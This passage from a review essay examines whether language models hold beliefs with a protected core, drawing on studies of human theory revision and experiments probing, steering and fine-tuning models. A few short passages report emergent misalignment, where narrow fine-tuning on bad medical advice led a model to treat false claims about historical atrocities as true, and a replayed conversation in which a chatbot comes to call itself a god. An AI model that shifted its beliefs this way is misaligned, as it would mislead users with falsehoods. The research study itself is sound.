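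3. **Exclude the data from the theory.** Some children who believed that things balance in the middle declared blocks with a hidden weight impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them.
4. **Hold the data in abeyance.** André-Marie Ampère left one of his own experiments unexplained for more than two years while he worked on his theory of electrodynamics.
5. **Reinterpret the data.** A six-year-old expected equal weights to tip a balance. When it stayed level, the child decided that the weights were too light.
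6. **Change the periphery of the theory.** An opponent of Galileo, who believed that the Moon was a perfect sphere, saw its mountains through the telescope. He concluded that a transparent crystal sphere surrounded them.
7. **Change the core of the theory.** Almost all chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, for Lavoisier's oxygen theory.

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, describe the first six responses as ways of preserving the theory. An exception for wet matches would fit most naturally under the sixth, so Chinn and Brewer would say it protects the theory, while Vasileiou and colleagues count it as a non-minimal change. When Chinn and Brewer tested the classification in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), the results generally supported it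 but led them to add an eighth response.

In the 1992 paper, Chinn and Brewer also reported an experiment in which 54 undergraduates read that a meteor had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. One group read five pages of varied evidence for the theory, and the other read about only one piece. Both then read two pieces of contrary evidence and an alternative theory that volcanoes were the cause. The most common response in both groups was to reject the contrary evidence (57 and 54 per cent of responses). One student objected that a small rock in a laboratory could not represent something as big and complicated as the Earth. Students who had read more evidence for the meteor theory changed theories in 23 per cent of responses, compared with 39 per cent for the others. This difference was smaller than Chinn and Brewer expected and is based on only 93 responses, but the groups'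 final ratings differed more clearly. On a ten-point scale, the first group still preferred the meteor theory, by 7.2 to 4.3, while the second preferred the volcano theory, by 6.1 to 4.5.

Chinn and Brewer call a belief entrenched if it has a lot of evidence behind it and helps explain many things, but their experiment varied only the evidence. Both a Bayesian and Quine would expect this result, so it can't show that people protect a belief because much depends on it.

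Quine and Friedman would both expect people to give up a theory more readily when they have a replacement. Chinn and Brewer tested this in 1993 by showing 64 undergraduates evidence against the meteor theory of the Cretaceous extinctions. Half of them first read about an alternative, the volcano theory. Belief in the meteor theory fell by 0.97 points in that half and by 0.72 in the other, but the difference was not reliable. Chinn and Brewer suggested that most undergraduates feel no pressing need for a theory of these extinctions. They also cited an earlier study of adolescents who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces when it sinks. Many of them kept this theory through a series of experiments that contradicted it, and gave it up only when someone told them the correct principle.

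### Whether central attitudes change less

Political psychologists have come closer to measuring centrality itself. They treat a person's political attitudes as a network, in which an attitude is central if it is strongly linked to many others. In theory, central attitudes should be harder to change because changing one would put it in conflict with the attitudes linked to it.

*Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) mapped these networks for individual Americans by asking them to imagine supporting one thing, such as gun rights, and rate how likely they would then be to support another. An attitude's centrality was the average strength of its links. Attitudes to the two main parties were usually more central than attitudes to issues. *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?* (Brandt, Sibley and Osborne, 2019) found a similar pattern in New Zealand.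 About a third of the Americans, however, had an issue or a value at the centre.

In two of the four studies, Cassario and Brandt measured people's attitudes again over the following weeks and found that central attitudes were more stable. Their results were mixed on whether people with densely connected attitudes were more stable overall. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) found that denser connections went with greater stability in attitudes to presidential candidates among 18,795 respondents to American election surveys. But attitudes may be stable for other reasons. For example, a person's view of their own party is likely to be familiar and firmly held as well as central. Cassario and Brandt say they did not test whether the links between attitudes cause the stability.

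A more direct test is to try to change people's minds. *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) reports three experiments that did this with about 3,500 American conservatives and liberals, using arguments that appealed to each side's own moral values. The arguments worked in nine of twelve attempts, but the experiments found no evidence that central attitudes were harder to change. Cassario and Brandt reply that these experiments covered only issues, so they may have missed the party loyalties at the core. That is a fair point, but if centrality protects attitudes by degrees, attitudes on more central issues should still have been harder to change than those on less central ones.

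*When Information Affects Attitudes* examined beliefs that people described as central to a deeply held attitude. Arguments against those beliefs weakened them for at least a week, and changed the attitude itself more than arguments against other relevant beliefs did. This is good evidence that the beliefs and attitudes were connected, but it gives no sign that the central beliefs were specially protected from revision.

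The right human comparison for a language model therefore depends on the task. A model that kept plausible rules in 56 per cent of forced choices would closely match Politzer and Carles's students, but it would seem unusually protective of those rules compared with the people who explained why a match didn't light. If the model is free to dismiss the new information, neither group is a good comparison. Chinn and Brewer's undergraduates, who rejected the contrary evidence more than half the time, would be a better starting point.

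## Whether language models have beliefs that could form a structure

Politzer and Carles could assume that their students had beliefs, but a researcher who gives a language model the same kind of problem can't assume that the model does. If a model has no beliefs, or adopts a new set in every conversation, it has nothing that could form a core and a periphery.

### What counts as a belief

Functionalists define a belief by what it does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers apply this idea to neural networks. They list the functions common sense assigns to belief, pick out a state inside the network, and check whether the state performs those functions. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein offer such a list in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They require a belief-like representation to be accurate on subjects the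 model should have learned about, to cohere with the model's other representations, to work the same way across subjects, and to guide the model's behavior.

This criterion requires some connection between beliefs. Taken strictly, it implies that the schoolboy who learned "sharks live in oceans" by rote and infers nothing from it doesn't believe it. A model that meets the criterion therefore has a web of beliefs of some kind, though how far the connections reach remains open. The criterion doesn't require the beliefs to be ranked, since a model could meet all four requirements and still settle every conflict between beliefs at random.

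Other criteria are based only on behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well by assuming that it has them and is rational. But assuming that a system is rational already assumes much of the coherence that a holist hopes to discover. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, adopt a less demanding view, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "superficialism". On this view, a belief is a stable pattern in what a system says and does, whatever produces the pattern inside it.

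A language model's beliefs can form a core and a periphery only if they are stable enough to rank, so the model must make the same claims across wordings, tasks and conversations. When claims conflict, it must also give them up in a fairly consistent order. To match Quine's account, it must keep the claims on which more depends. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) also treats a belief as core because of its structural role, and adds that a model that yields to pressure in conversation may still contain something like Wittgenstein's hinges.

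### When a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, instead test whether a state is a belief by considering what it is for. Someone who believes they are a head chef is mistaken if they aren't one, but someone who only imagines it is not, because beliefs are supposed to be true. The states of a model that has only learned to predict text are supposed to help it do that. Such a model may contain an accurate picture of the world, but a simpler, false picture would serve its purpose better if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these models generally have no beliefs and that norms of rationality don't apply to them.

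Developers usually train a model further, though, with people rating its answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire truth as part of their purpose and so become beliefs. They concede that raters can only reward what they themselves think is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue instead that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. This reply seems strong, because natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, whether or not their beliefs were true, and people still have beliefs.

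The argument about purpose is more persuasive as an account of when inconsistency is a fault. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but models learn from text that is full of them, so a model that asserts a claim in one place and denies it in another may be reproducing its training text faithfully. If the model is also supposed to be truthful, the inconsistency is a fault, because the two answers can't both be true. Most chatbots have been trained both to reproduce text and to be truthful, so inconsistent answers don't show which training is responsible.

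Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes a claim p. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of agreeing, as(p), and all the ways of disagreeing, ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model asked whether a claim is true gives 0.6 to "yes" or equivalents, 0.2 to "no" or equivalents, and 0.2 to evasions, its credence in the claim is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Under this formula, a model's credences in p and not-p need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think they ought to, and rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that a lake contains sharks and 0.5 that it doesn't. Its error can be measured by taking the difference between each credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), squaring the differences,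 and adding them. The error is 0.34 if there are sharks and 0.74 if there aren't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would be more accurate in both cases, with errors of 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce showed that credences that break the rules of probability can always be improved in this way.

Hofweber and colleagues expect a belief with a higher credence to be harder to give up. But credence in this sense is degree of certainty, and the formula doesn't account for how many other claims depend on p. A model could give up its beliefs in exact order of credence, lowest first, and still have no core in Quine's sense.

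### One believer or many

Even a model that ought to be coherent may not have beliefs that anyone can revise. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for doubt. A model may simulate many believers without being one. It may be more like a database. Fine-tuning may not engage any procedure for revising beliefs. A model can also express uncertainty in two ways that need not agree.

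The idea of a simulator comes from Jacob Andreas, who proposed in 2022 that a model represents the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating and has none of its own. If so, a model represents different beliefs about whether the Earth moves when it plays Aristotle than when it helps a physics student, and a developer who edits that fact in the model can't tell whose belief has changed.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a role changes what a model treats as true or only what it writes. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters. For each character, they wrote false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that the ether transmits light. A probe scored the claims on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. In a separate test, the researchers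 presented a claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

A prompt describing the character was enough to make the model adopt the identity every time, but it barely moved the probe scores. The researchers then compared three kinds of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
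|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice. The model trained on this advice was not playing a character. Its shift was measured on false claims about historical atrocities, while its percentages cover false claims on many subjects.

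The model trained on answers in character stood by 65 per cent of the claims that both the character and modern science accept. So it could play Darwin fluently and, under slight pressure, drop most of Darwin's beliefs that we don't share. That is hard to explain if every role comes with its own complete set of beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be measuring plausibility instead of belief, but its scores did predict, though not strongly, which claims the model would defend.

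Conversations can have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic science. They then replayed conversations to Google's Gemma 3 as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in another it ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe classed false answers about the conversation's topic as true and true ones as false. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

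Answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. But nobody in those conversations had disputed the physics of sound, and a peripheral belief, such as one about an obscure bus route, would probably have stayed the same too. The result therefore doesn't show that models have a stable core of beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's beliefs vary between runs. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Beliefs therefore seem to depend partly on the weights and partly on the conversation, and a claim that a model protects in one conversation isn't a core belief unless the model also protects it in most others.

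### A believer or a database

People don't expect a database to reconcile its entries, and if two conflict, the people who compiled it are at fault. A database entry also has no effect until someone looks it up, whereas a single belief can affect many different decisions.

Smolin and Wilder tested language models for this second property. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, three about how likely the answer was and 13 that called for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then fitted a statistical model that represents the language model's belief about each case as one hidden number, and used some of the language model's responses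 to predict the others.

For the most capable models, these predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. The same rule can be stated as acting when the probability is above one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accepting a bet at two to one. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at higher confidence, but the strongest models showed little of this effect.

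The results count against the comparison with a database, at least for capable models, but they don't yet show that a model's beliefs form a web. All 16 questions about a patient concern the same claim, that this patient has kidney disease. The study therefore shows that a model can use one belief in many ways, but not whether that belief is connected to different ones.

Studies of models' internals also find states that function in some ways like beliefs. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering a model, by altering its activations in the direction a probe had found, reliably changed its behavior. Probes trained on varied subjects also found a consistent direction for truth. Coherence, the requirement that matters most to a holist, was only moderate.

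In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), researchers steered models towards treating an answer they had just given as wrong, and the models became much more likely to retract it. Steering them the other way made them stick to it. The first kind of steering also led models to produce further facts, such as a person's birthplace, that they could check the answer against. This is close to what Quine would expect of a believer who doubts a claim and tests it against related ones.

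The weakest part of the case concerns the reasons models give for their choices. Freedman and Toni asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software tools, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its earlier choices. These weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but the models named the attribute with the most influence on a choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. In 314 cases where the model named a different attribute, deleting the one it named changed its choice 36 per cent of the time, while deleting the one identified from its earlier choices changed it 59 per cent.

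Some of the mismatches were near ties, and disagreement fell to 11 per cent where one attribute clearly dominated. Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief": it is stable enough to support predictions, but the model can only partly report it. A model's explanation of why it keeps a claim is therefore poor evidence of what depends on that claim, so researchers looking for a core have to change something and see what else changes.

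### Whether fine-tuning revises beliefs

Hase and colleagues point out that nothing in a model's training obviously teaches it to revise beliefs. The text and raters' judgements it learns from are fixed, so learning from them doesn't require it to take in new information and adjust every belief that information affects. If a developer then fine-tunes the model to complete "Beyoncé's latest album is" with a new title, there is no particular reason to expect its other beliefs about Beyoncé to change accordingly. In Hase and colleagues' own editing experiment, related beliefs mostly didn't. They also note that models in training sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative, which is one sign of a learned ability to revise beliefs.

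Hofweber and colleagues go further and describe fine-tuning as a change made to a model from outside, more like surgery than persuasion. In their view, the result should be coherent, but the change itself is neither rational nor irrational. They also doubt that present models have evidence at all, since the models don't perceive anything. That seems too strong for conversations. Hofweber and colleagues count being told something as evidence for a person, and a user telling a model that there is a shark in a lake is at least similar.

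The emergent misalignment results support the doubt about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made models more inclined to treat false claims about historical atrocities as true. The change spread far beyond medicine, so the model's states are connected, but false claims about medicine are not evidence for false claims about atrocities. If a claim's "neighbours" are whatever changes along with it in fine-tuning, they may not be the claims that logically depend on it.

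### Two ways of being unsure

A model that is 80 per cent confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* could express this by giving that title a probability of 80 per cent as its next words, or by being almost certain to write "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure". Hase and colleagues observe that a developer who raises that probability to 95 per cent may not change the written statement, and that nobody knows whether the probability or the statement better reflects what the model has learned.

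Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' written probabilities with their decisions about medical diagnosis. If a written probability sums up everything the model has taken into account, its decision should not further help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model writes "30%" for two groups of patients but orders tests for only one group, and more people in that group turn out to be ill. Then the model was using information that was not reflected in the written probability. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps, but they were small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that, for the best models, one written probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

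So a written probability is a fair measure of the certainty behind a capable model's decisions. Neither study compared it with next-word probabilities, which the formula for credence uses. A researcher who wants to hold certainty constant while varying centrality would be wise to measure certainty both ways.

### Certainty and stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closest to separating how strongly a model holds a belief from how that belief fits with its other beliefs. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also treat it as possible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile.

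They measure the stability of a belief P against other claims that the model doesn't reject. Stability is the proportion of these claims x for which P, given x, stays above the threshold for belief. If P stays above it for 880 of 1,000 such claims, its stability is 0.88. To estimate this, they trained probes in 12 models on sentences of the form "Given x, P" about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

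A belief's probability typically accounted for between 39 and 47 per cent of the variation in stability. Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs with similar probabilities and had a simulated user dispute both. The model's confidence in the less stable belief changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were small, and only 12 of the 36 were clearly different from zero. In one of those 12, confidence in the more stable belief changed more. The measure also counts a rise in confidence as a change, so the results don't show that models gave up the less stable beliefs more often.

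The probabilities were nearly coherent. Hardly any pair of claims satisfied the rules of probability exactly, but changing each probability slightly, typically by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, would have been enough to satisfy them.

This is good evidence that certainty isn't all that matters, but stability doesn't measure centrality. It measures how well P survives other claims, which doesn't tell us how many of them depend on P. A belief connected to nothing, like the schoolboy's belief about sharks, would be almost perfectly stable because no other claim could count against it.

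### Why training might or might not produce a core

Training should arguably give models something like Quine's core. Few texts state that dropped objects fall, but recipes, crime novels and accident reports all depend on it, so a model predicts them better if it uses that fact. Many unrelated texts therefore push the weights in the same direction, whereas a fact about a minor footballer affects the weights only through the few texts that mention him. If the model uses the same weights wherever it uses the fact that dropped objects fall, changing them would disturb its predictions almost everywhere, which is close to what Quine meant by a central belief.

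The argument has a gap, because upheaval restrains a person who notices or expects it, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the weights to predict the new documents. If that ruins many other beliefs, the damage doesn't affect training unless those beliefs also help predict the new documents. Sometimes they do, since a document claiming that dropped objects rise will still describe people sitting on chairs. But this protects the other beliefs much less than continuing to train on the original texts would.

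The opposing argument is that training rewards prediction, so a model may hold a fact firmly just because the fact is common. "Paris is the capital of France" appears constantly, but most of what a model has learned about the world would stay true if the French government moved to Lyon. A model might hold that fact more firmly than a principle of chemistry that explains thousands of reactions but that few people write down. It also learns from fiction, jokes and errors, which regularly contradict even the most basic facts, so it has had practice at accepting the denial of almost any fact in the right context. Developers may also influence which beliefs a model holds most firmly by training it to stand firm on subjects such as vaccines, regardless of how much else depends on those beliefs.

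Both arguments could be partly right. Facts with many consequences tend to come up often, so if only the frequent facts in a model were hard to change, the model would still seem to have a core in most everyday examples.

### Telling dependence from frequency

The two explanations make different predictions when frequency and dependence come apart:

| Test | If dependence protects a belief | If frequency protects it |
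|---|---|---|
| Two equally common facts, one with many more consequences | The one with more consequences is harder to dislodge | They are equally hard to dislodge |
| Two facts with equally many consequences, one far more common | They are equally hard to dislodge | The common one is harder to dislodge |
| An alternative to the fact that preserves most of its consequences | Resistance falls | Resistance hardly changes |

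The two facts in each pair must also start with the same certainty, or a difference in resistance might reflect only a difference in certainty. The third test adapts the story of Emily and the forged adoption papers. It is more telling than the others because its result would be hard to reproduce with a Bayesian account that gives upheaval no role, provided the alternative is no more probable than the one it replaces.

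The researcher also has to measure dependence in the model, not in the world. Chemistry depends on the conservation of energy, but a particular model may have learned the two separately. One check is to change a belief and see whether the model's answers about its consequences change too. If they don't, the belief wasn't central for that model, however hard it was to shift. A cleaner method is to train a small model from scratch on text about an invented world, where researchers decide how often each fact appears and how much follows from it. Hofweber and colleagues also recommend artificial training text, because it lets researchers control how many contradictions a model learns from.

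## Whether models protect general facts when forced to choose

Kim and Thorne ran the first direct test of whether language models have core beliefs. They gave each model a report that clashed with a general fact and recorded whether the model gave up the fact or blamed something else. They didn't separate how much depends on a fact from how often the fact appears, and their newest model came out in 2023, so the results are best read as a record of older models. But the test shows how much a model's apparent core depends on the questions it is asked.

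### Building the conflicts

The general facts came from WorldTree, a collection of one-sentence facts that explain the answers to school science questions. Kim and Thorne started with 9,727 sentences and kept 1,779. They left out definitions, tautologies, vague statements, and statements they considered closer to ethics or logic than to science. They also left out facts for which it was hard to think of a counterexample.

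For each remaining fact, GPT-3.5 wrote a contrary observation and five possible explanations. The first explanation denied the fact outright, the second denied it only for "some" cases, and the model could choose the other three freely. Kim and Thorne deleted 70 repetitive items, leaving 1,709, and corrected others. For each item, they chose by hand one explanation that didn't deny the fact. They didn't check that these explanations were scientifically sound, because scientists also speculate.

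One item starts from the fact that young amphibians live in water. The observation is "I observed a young amphibian living on land instead of in water", and the model meets it in three tasks:

| Task | What else the model sees | Question | Answer that protects the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction | (A) Young amphibians do not live in water. (B) Food or shelter on land may affect where young amphibians live. | Which is the best explanation? | B |
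| Revision | (A) Young amphibians live in water. (B) No unusual predators or competitors are driving young amphibians onto land. | Which is more likely to be revised? | B |
| Argument generation | The hypothesis that young amphibians live in water | What is the conclusion? | One that blames something else, such as a misidentified animal |

(The paper's illustration prints option A of the revision task as a denial. Its definition of the task, and the form that human participants filled in, use the fact itself.)

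The score, called the peripheral response ratio, is the share of items on which the model blames something peripheral. A model that chose at random would score about 50 per cent in the first two tasks. In the third task, where models wrote their own answers, Kim and Thorne scored generously. A response counted as peripheral if it stopped short of rejecting the hypothesis completely, or if it mentioned any outside condition or possible error. For example, one Llama 2 answer concluded that mirrors don't form images by reflecting light, but it counted as protecting the fact because it added that other factors might be involved.

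### What the models did

Kim and Thorne gave the tasks to nine models without any worked examples. The table shows how often each model protected the general fact:

| Model | Revision | Abduction | Argument generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 81.3% | 61.0% | 6.0% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 48.9% | 66.2% | 12.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 34.2% | 81.0% | 10.5% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 7.1% | 83.1% | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
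| Llama 2 13B | 42.8% | 64.3% | 38.4% |
| Phi-2 | 62.0% | 90.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.2% | 83.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.6% | 79.5% | 32.5% |

Every model protected the general fact in most abduction items, but only Flan-T5-Base and Phi-2 did so in most revision items. GPT-4 protected it in only 15.6 per cent of revision items, far below chance, which suggests that it consistently chose the general fact as the statement to revise. For example, when told of a kidney outside the abdomen, it chose to revise "kidney is located in the abdomen" rather than the claim that nobody had made a mistake.

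The Flan-T5 models, a family from Google, gave the oddest results. Larger models protected the fact more often in the abduction task but much less often in the revision task. It is hard to believe that the smallest model had the firmest core, especially as it protected only 6 per cent of facts when it had to write its own conclusion. The written conclusions are also poor evidence, because between 46 and 59 per cent of the family's answers were nonsensical or ambiguous, such as a bare "No", compared with 1.7 per cent of GPT-4's.

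Kim and Thorne concluded that the models fit holism only in some contexts. They suggested that the abduction task encourages a model to look for outside conditions, while the revision task makes it judge the fact directly.

### Ten people and one small model

For comparison, five people did the abduction task and five others did the revision task, with 100 items each. On the abduction task, all five protected the fact more than half the time, and two did so in over 95 items. On the revision task, three protected it more than half the time, and the other two still did so more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

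Five people per task are too few to establish how people in general behave. The larger studies of human revision suggest the opposite, since most of the explanations that Vasileiou and colleagues collected changed the general rule. Even where the models' overall scores resembled people's, the models and people rarely agreed on which facts to protect. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4's average kappa with the human participants was 0.12 for abduction and 0.01 for revision. Interpreting these values properly also requires knowing how well the participants agreed with one another.

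Kim and Thorne also tried to change what GPT-2 had stored by fine-tuning it on three kinds of sentence: denials of ordinary facts from a fact-checking dataset, denials of the general science facts, and reports of only the contrary observations. They then checked whether it called the original fact false. The two kinds of denial ended up about equally effective, though early in training GPT-2 gave up the general science facts more readily than the ordinary ones. Training on the contrary observations did not lead GPT-2 to reject the general facts.

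The first result counts against the idea that GPT-2 protected general facts from training, though the two sets of facts it compares could have differed in how firmly GPT-2 held them. Kim and Thorne declined to interpret the second result as protection, although it looks like it. Models often fail to infer the implications of what they learn in fine-tuning, so GPT-2 may not have connected the amphibian on land with the general fact. A careful reader wouldn't have given up the general fact on that evidence either. Researchers have since run much larger fine-tuning experiments on newer models.

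### Were the facts part of a core?

GPT-4's low revision score is not strong evidence against a core, because the test leaves out likely core beliefs. Kim and Thorne accept that Quine's core includes logic and mathematics, but their items exclude logical statements and definitions, so a model could refuse to give up any law of logic and still score zero. They probably also removed other core beliefs when they dropped facts with no easy counterexample, since a fact is hard to imagine false when a great deal depends on it.

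The facts that remain also differ greatly in centrality. Most of physiology would be wrong if the circulatory system did not carry blood around the body, but almost nothing else would change if a desert turned out to be cold. The peripheral response ratio averages over both kinds of fact, so it can't show whether models protect a fact more when more depends on it, as Quine's explanation predicts. Anyone with the 1,709 items and the models' answers could test this by rating how much depends on each fact and checking whether models protect the higher-rated facts more.

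Many of the facts are also generics, which are generalisations without a word such as "all" or "most". Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain that the truth of a generic depends only loosely on how many members of the group fit it. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks do, while "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are. One amphibian on land, like the shark in the lake, doesn't contradict the general fact. Some of Kim and Thorne's items involve no conflict. One pairs "a metal is usually a solid at room temperature" with the true observation that mercury is a liquid, which the word "usually" allows for.

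Some items give the model nothing to revise, but others have the opposite problem. "I observed that sunlight does not produce heat" reports a general conclusion rather than a single event. Anyone who accepts it has already rejected the fact, so the model can keep the fact only by calling the speaker mistaken.

Models often read generics too strictly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning about generics and found that most either treated the generics as universal statements or failed to distinguish conclusions that usually hold from those that must. If GPT-4 took "young amphibians live in water" to mean that they all do, it was right to say that the amphibian on land refutes it. Its mistake would then be about what the sentence means, and its answer would not show how strongly it protects beliefs that really are under threat.

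A model might also abandon a general fact after reading almost any additional sentence. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) took generics that seven models had accepted, such as "Birds fly", and asked about them again after adding an example. Agreement fell in all seven models when the example was an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", but it also fell after supporting examples such as "Owls fly" and after irrelevant remarks. With made-up generics of the form "Birds have property P", one model's agreement dropped below 10 per cent after a supporting example. Kim and Thorne used no supporting or irrelevant observations, so we can't separate the effect of the counterexample from this general instability in their scores.

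### The wording of the revision task

In the revision task, the model must choose whether to revise a general fact or the denial of some special circumstance. In one item, the speaker has observed a celestial object closer to the Earth than the Moon. The model can revise the claim that the Moon is the closest such object, or the claim that no extraordinary asteroids or comets are passing by. To protect the first claim, it has to choose the second and work out that revising it means accepting that some are passing by. People rarely hold such negative claims as separate beliefs, so it is odd to ask which of the two they would revise when only one looks like something they already believed.

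The task also leaves out an answer many people would give, that the Moon is normally the closest object. GPT-3.5 had written a "some" version of each denial, but the two-option tasks didn't offer it. A model could therefore express an exception only by rejecting the general fact, which counts as failing to protect it. In the human studies, the answer "the match was wet" was ambiguous in the same way.

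The models might also have reasonably taken the observation as given. The prompt begins with something the user claims to have seen, followed by an instruction to answer "considering the observation", and people answering a puzzle don't usually dispute its premise. Kim and Thorne compared 125 items whose peripheral option denied the observation with 125 whose peripheral option offered an outside condition. The models protected the general fact more often when they could do so without calling the observer mistaken. Kim and Thorne had expected the reverse from a model with a well-ordered web, because a single sighting is about as peripheral as a belief can be. They suggested that models aren't used to denying claims in a prompt.

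This can only partly explain the results, because models don't accept everything they read. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o science questions with and without a passage of false evidence. The false evidence lowered its accuracy only from 73 to 67.5 per cent, and its average stated confidence from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent. When a passage contained both the true evidence and sentences contradicting it, the model did almost as well as with the true evidence alone. But GPT-4o could ignore the false statements because it only had to answer a science question, whereas in the revision task the question is about the observation itself.

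### How one model can pass and fail

Someone with a single, stable set of beliefs could answer the way GPT-4 did. Asked what best explains the amphibian on land, they would say that it found food there, since "young amphibians do not live in water" generalises too far from one animal. Asked which statement needs revising, they would pick "young amphibians live in water", because it ought to mention exceptions. Kim and Thorne's measure counts the first answer as protecting the core and the second as giving it up, but the two answers are consistent. So the model need not have changed its view of amphibians to produce the gap of 64 percentage points between the two tasks.

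A model can also use different shortcuts to answer the two questions. In the abduction task, option B usually gives a reason while option A only repeats the observation in general form, so a model that prefers explanatory sentences will do well. In the revision task, option A is usually the sentence that most plainly contradicts the observation, so a model that looks for the contradiction will do badly. Larger models are probably better at spotting both explanations and contradictions, which would account for the opposite trends in the Flan-T5 family even if what the models protect doesn't change. Kim and Thorne didn't test this explanation, but it fits the numbers better than the idea that models gain a core in one task and lose it in the other as they get larger.

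More recent models also give conflicting answers to closely related questions. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated conversations about invented things with names such as "Kitylu", so that models could not rely on stored knowledge. Each conversation set out some general rules and a conclusion they supported, then added facts one at a time. After each fact, the researchers asked the model whether the conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it.

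When GPT-5-mini had accepted a conclusion and the next fact defeated it, the model correctly said that the fact weakened the conclusion 95.4 per cent of the time, but gave the right verdict on the conclusion itself only 20.3 per cent of the time. Google's Gemma 4 31B recognised 97 per cent of the weakening facts when it was first asked whether the conclusion still held, but 26 per cent when that question came second. GPT-5.1 correctly dropped an accepted conclusion that the next fact defeated in only 3.5 per cent of cases, although it did much better when the rules concerned categories and subcategories. Reasoning at length before answering almost removed the problem for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini also reasoned first and still had it.

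These models kept particular conclusions, whereas GPT-4 had been ready to revise general facts, so the experiment doesn't reproduce Kim and Thorne's result. It does show that a model's answers about whether something counts against a claim and whether the claim is still true may not match, even when the model has no stake in the claim.

### Tests of whether a conclusion should go

Two other tests of revision look similar to Kim and Thorne's but measure something else. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, introduced a dataset called Belief-R, which adapts a psychological experiment by Ruth Byrne. A model first reads that if a woman has an essay to finish she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It concludes that she will study late. It then reads one of two further statements:

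- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

The first suggests that she also needs the library to be open, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study there. The second only gives her another reason to go, so the model should keep its conclusion. Most people in Byrne's original study answered this way.

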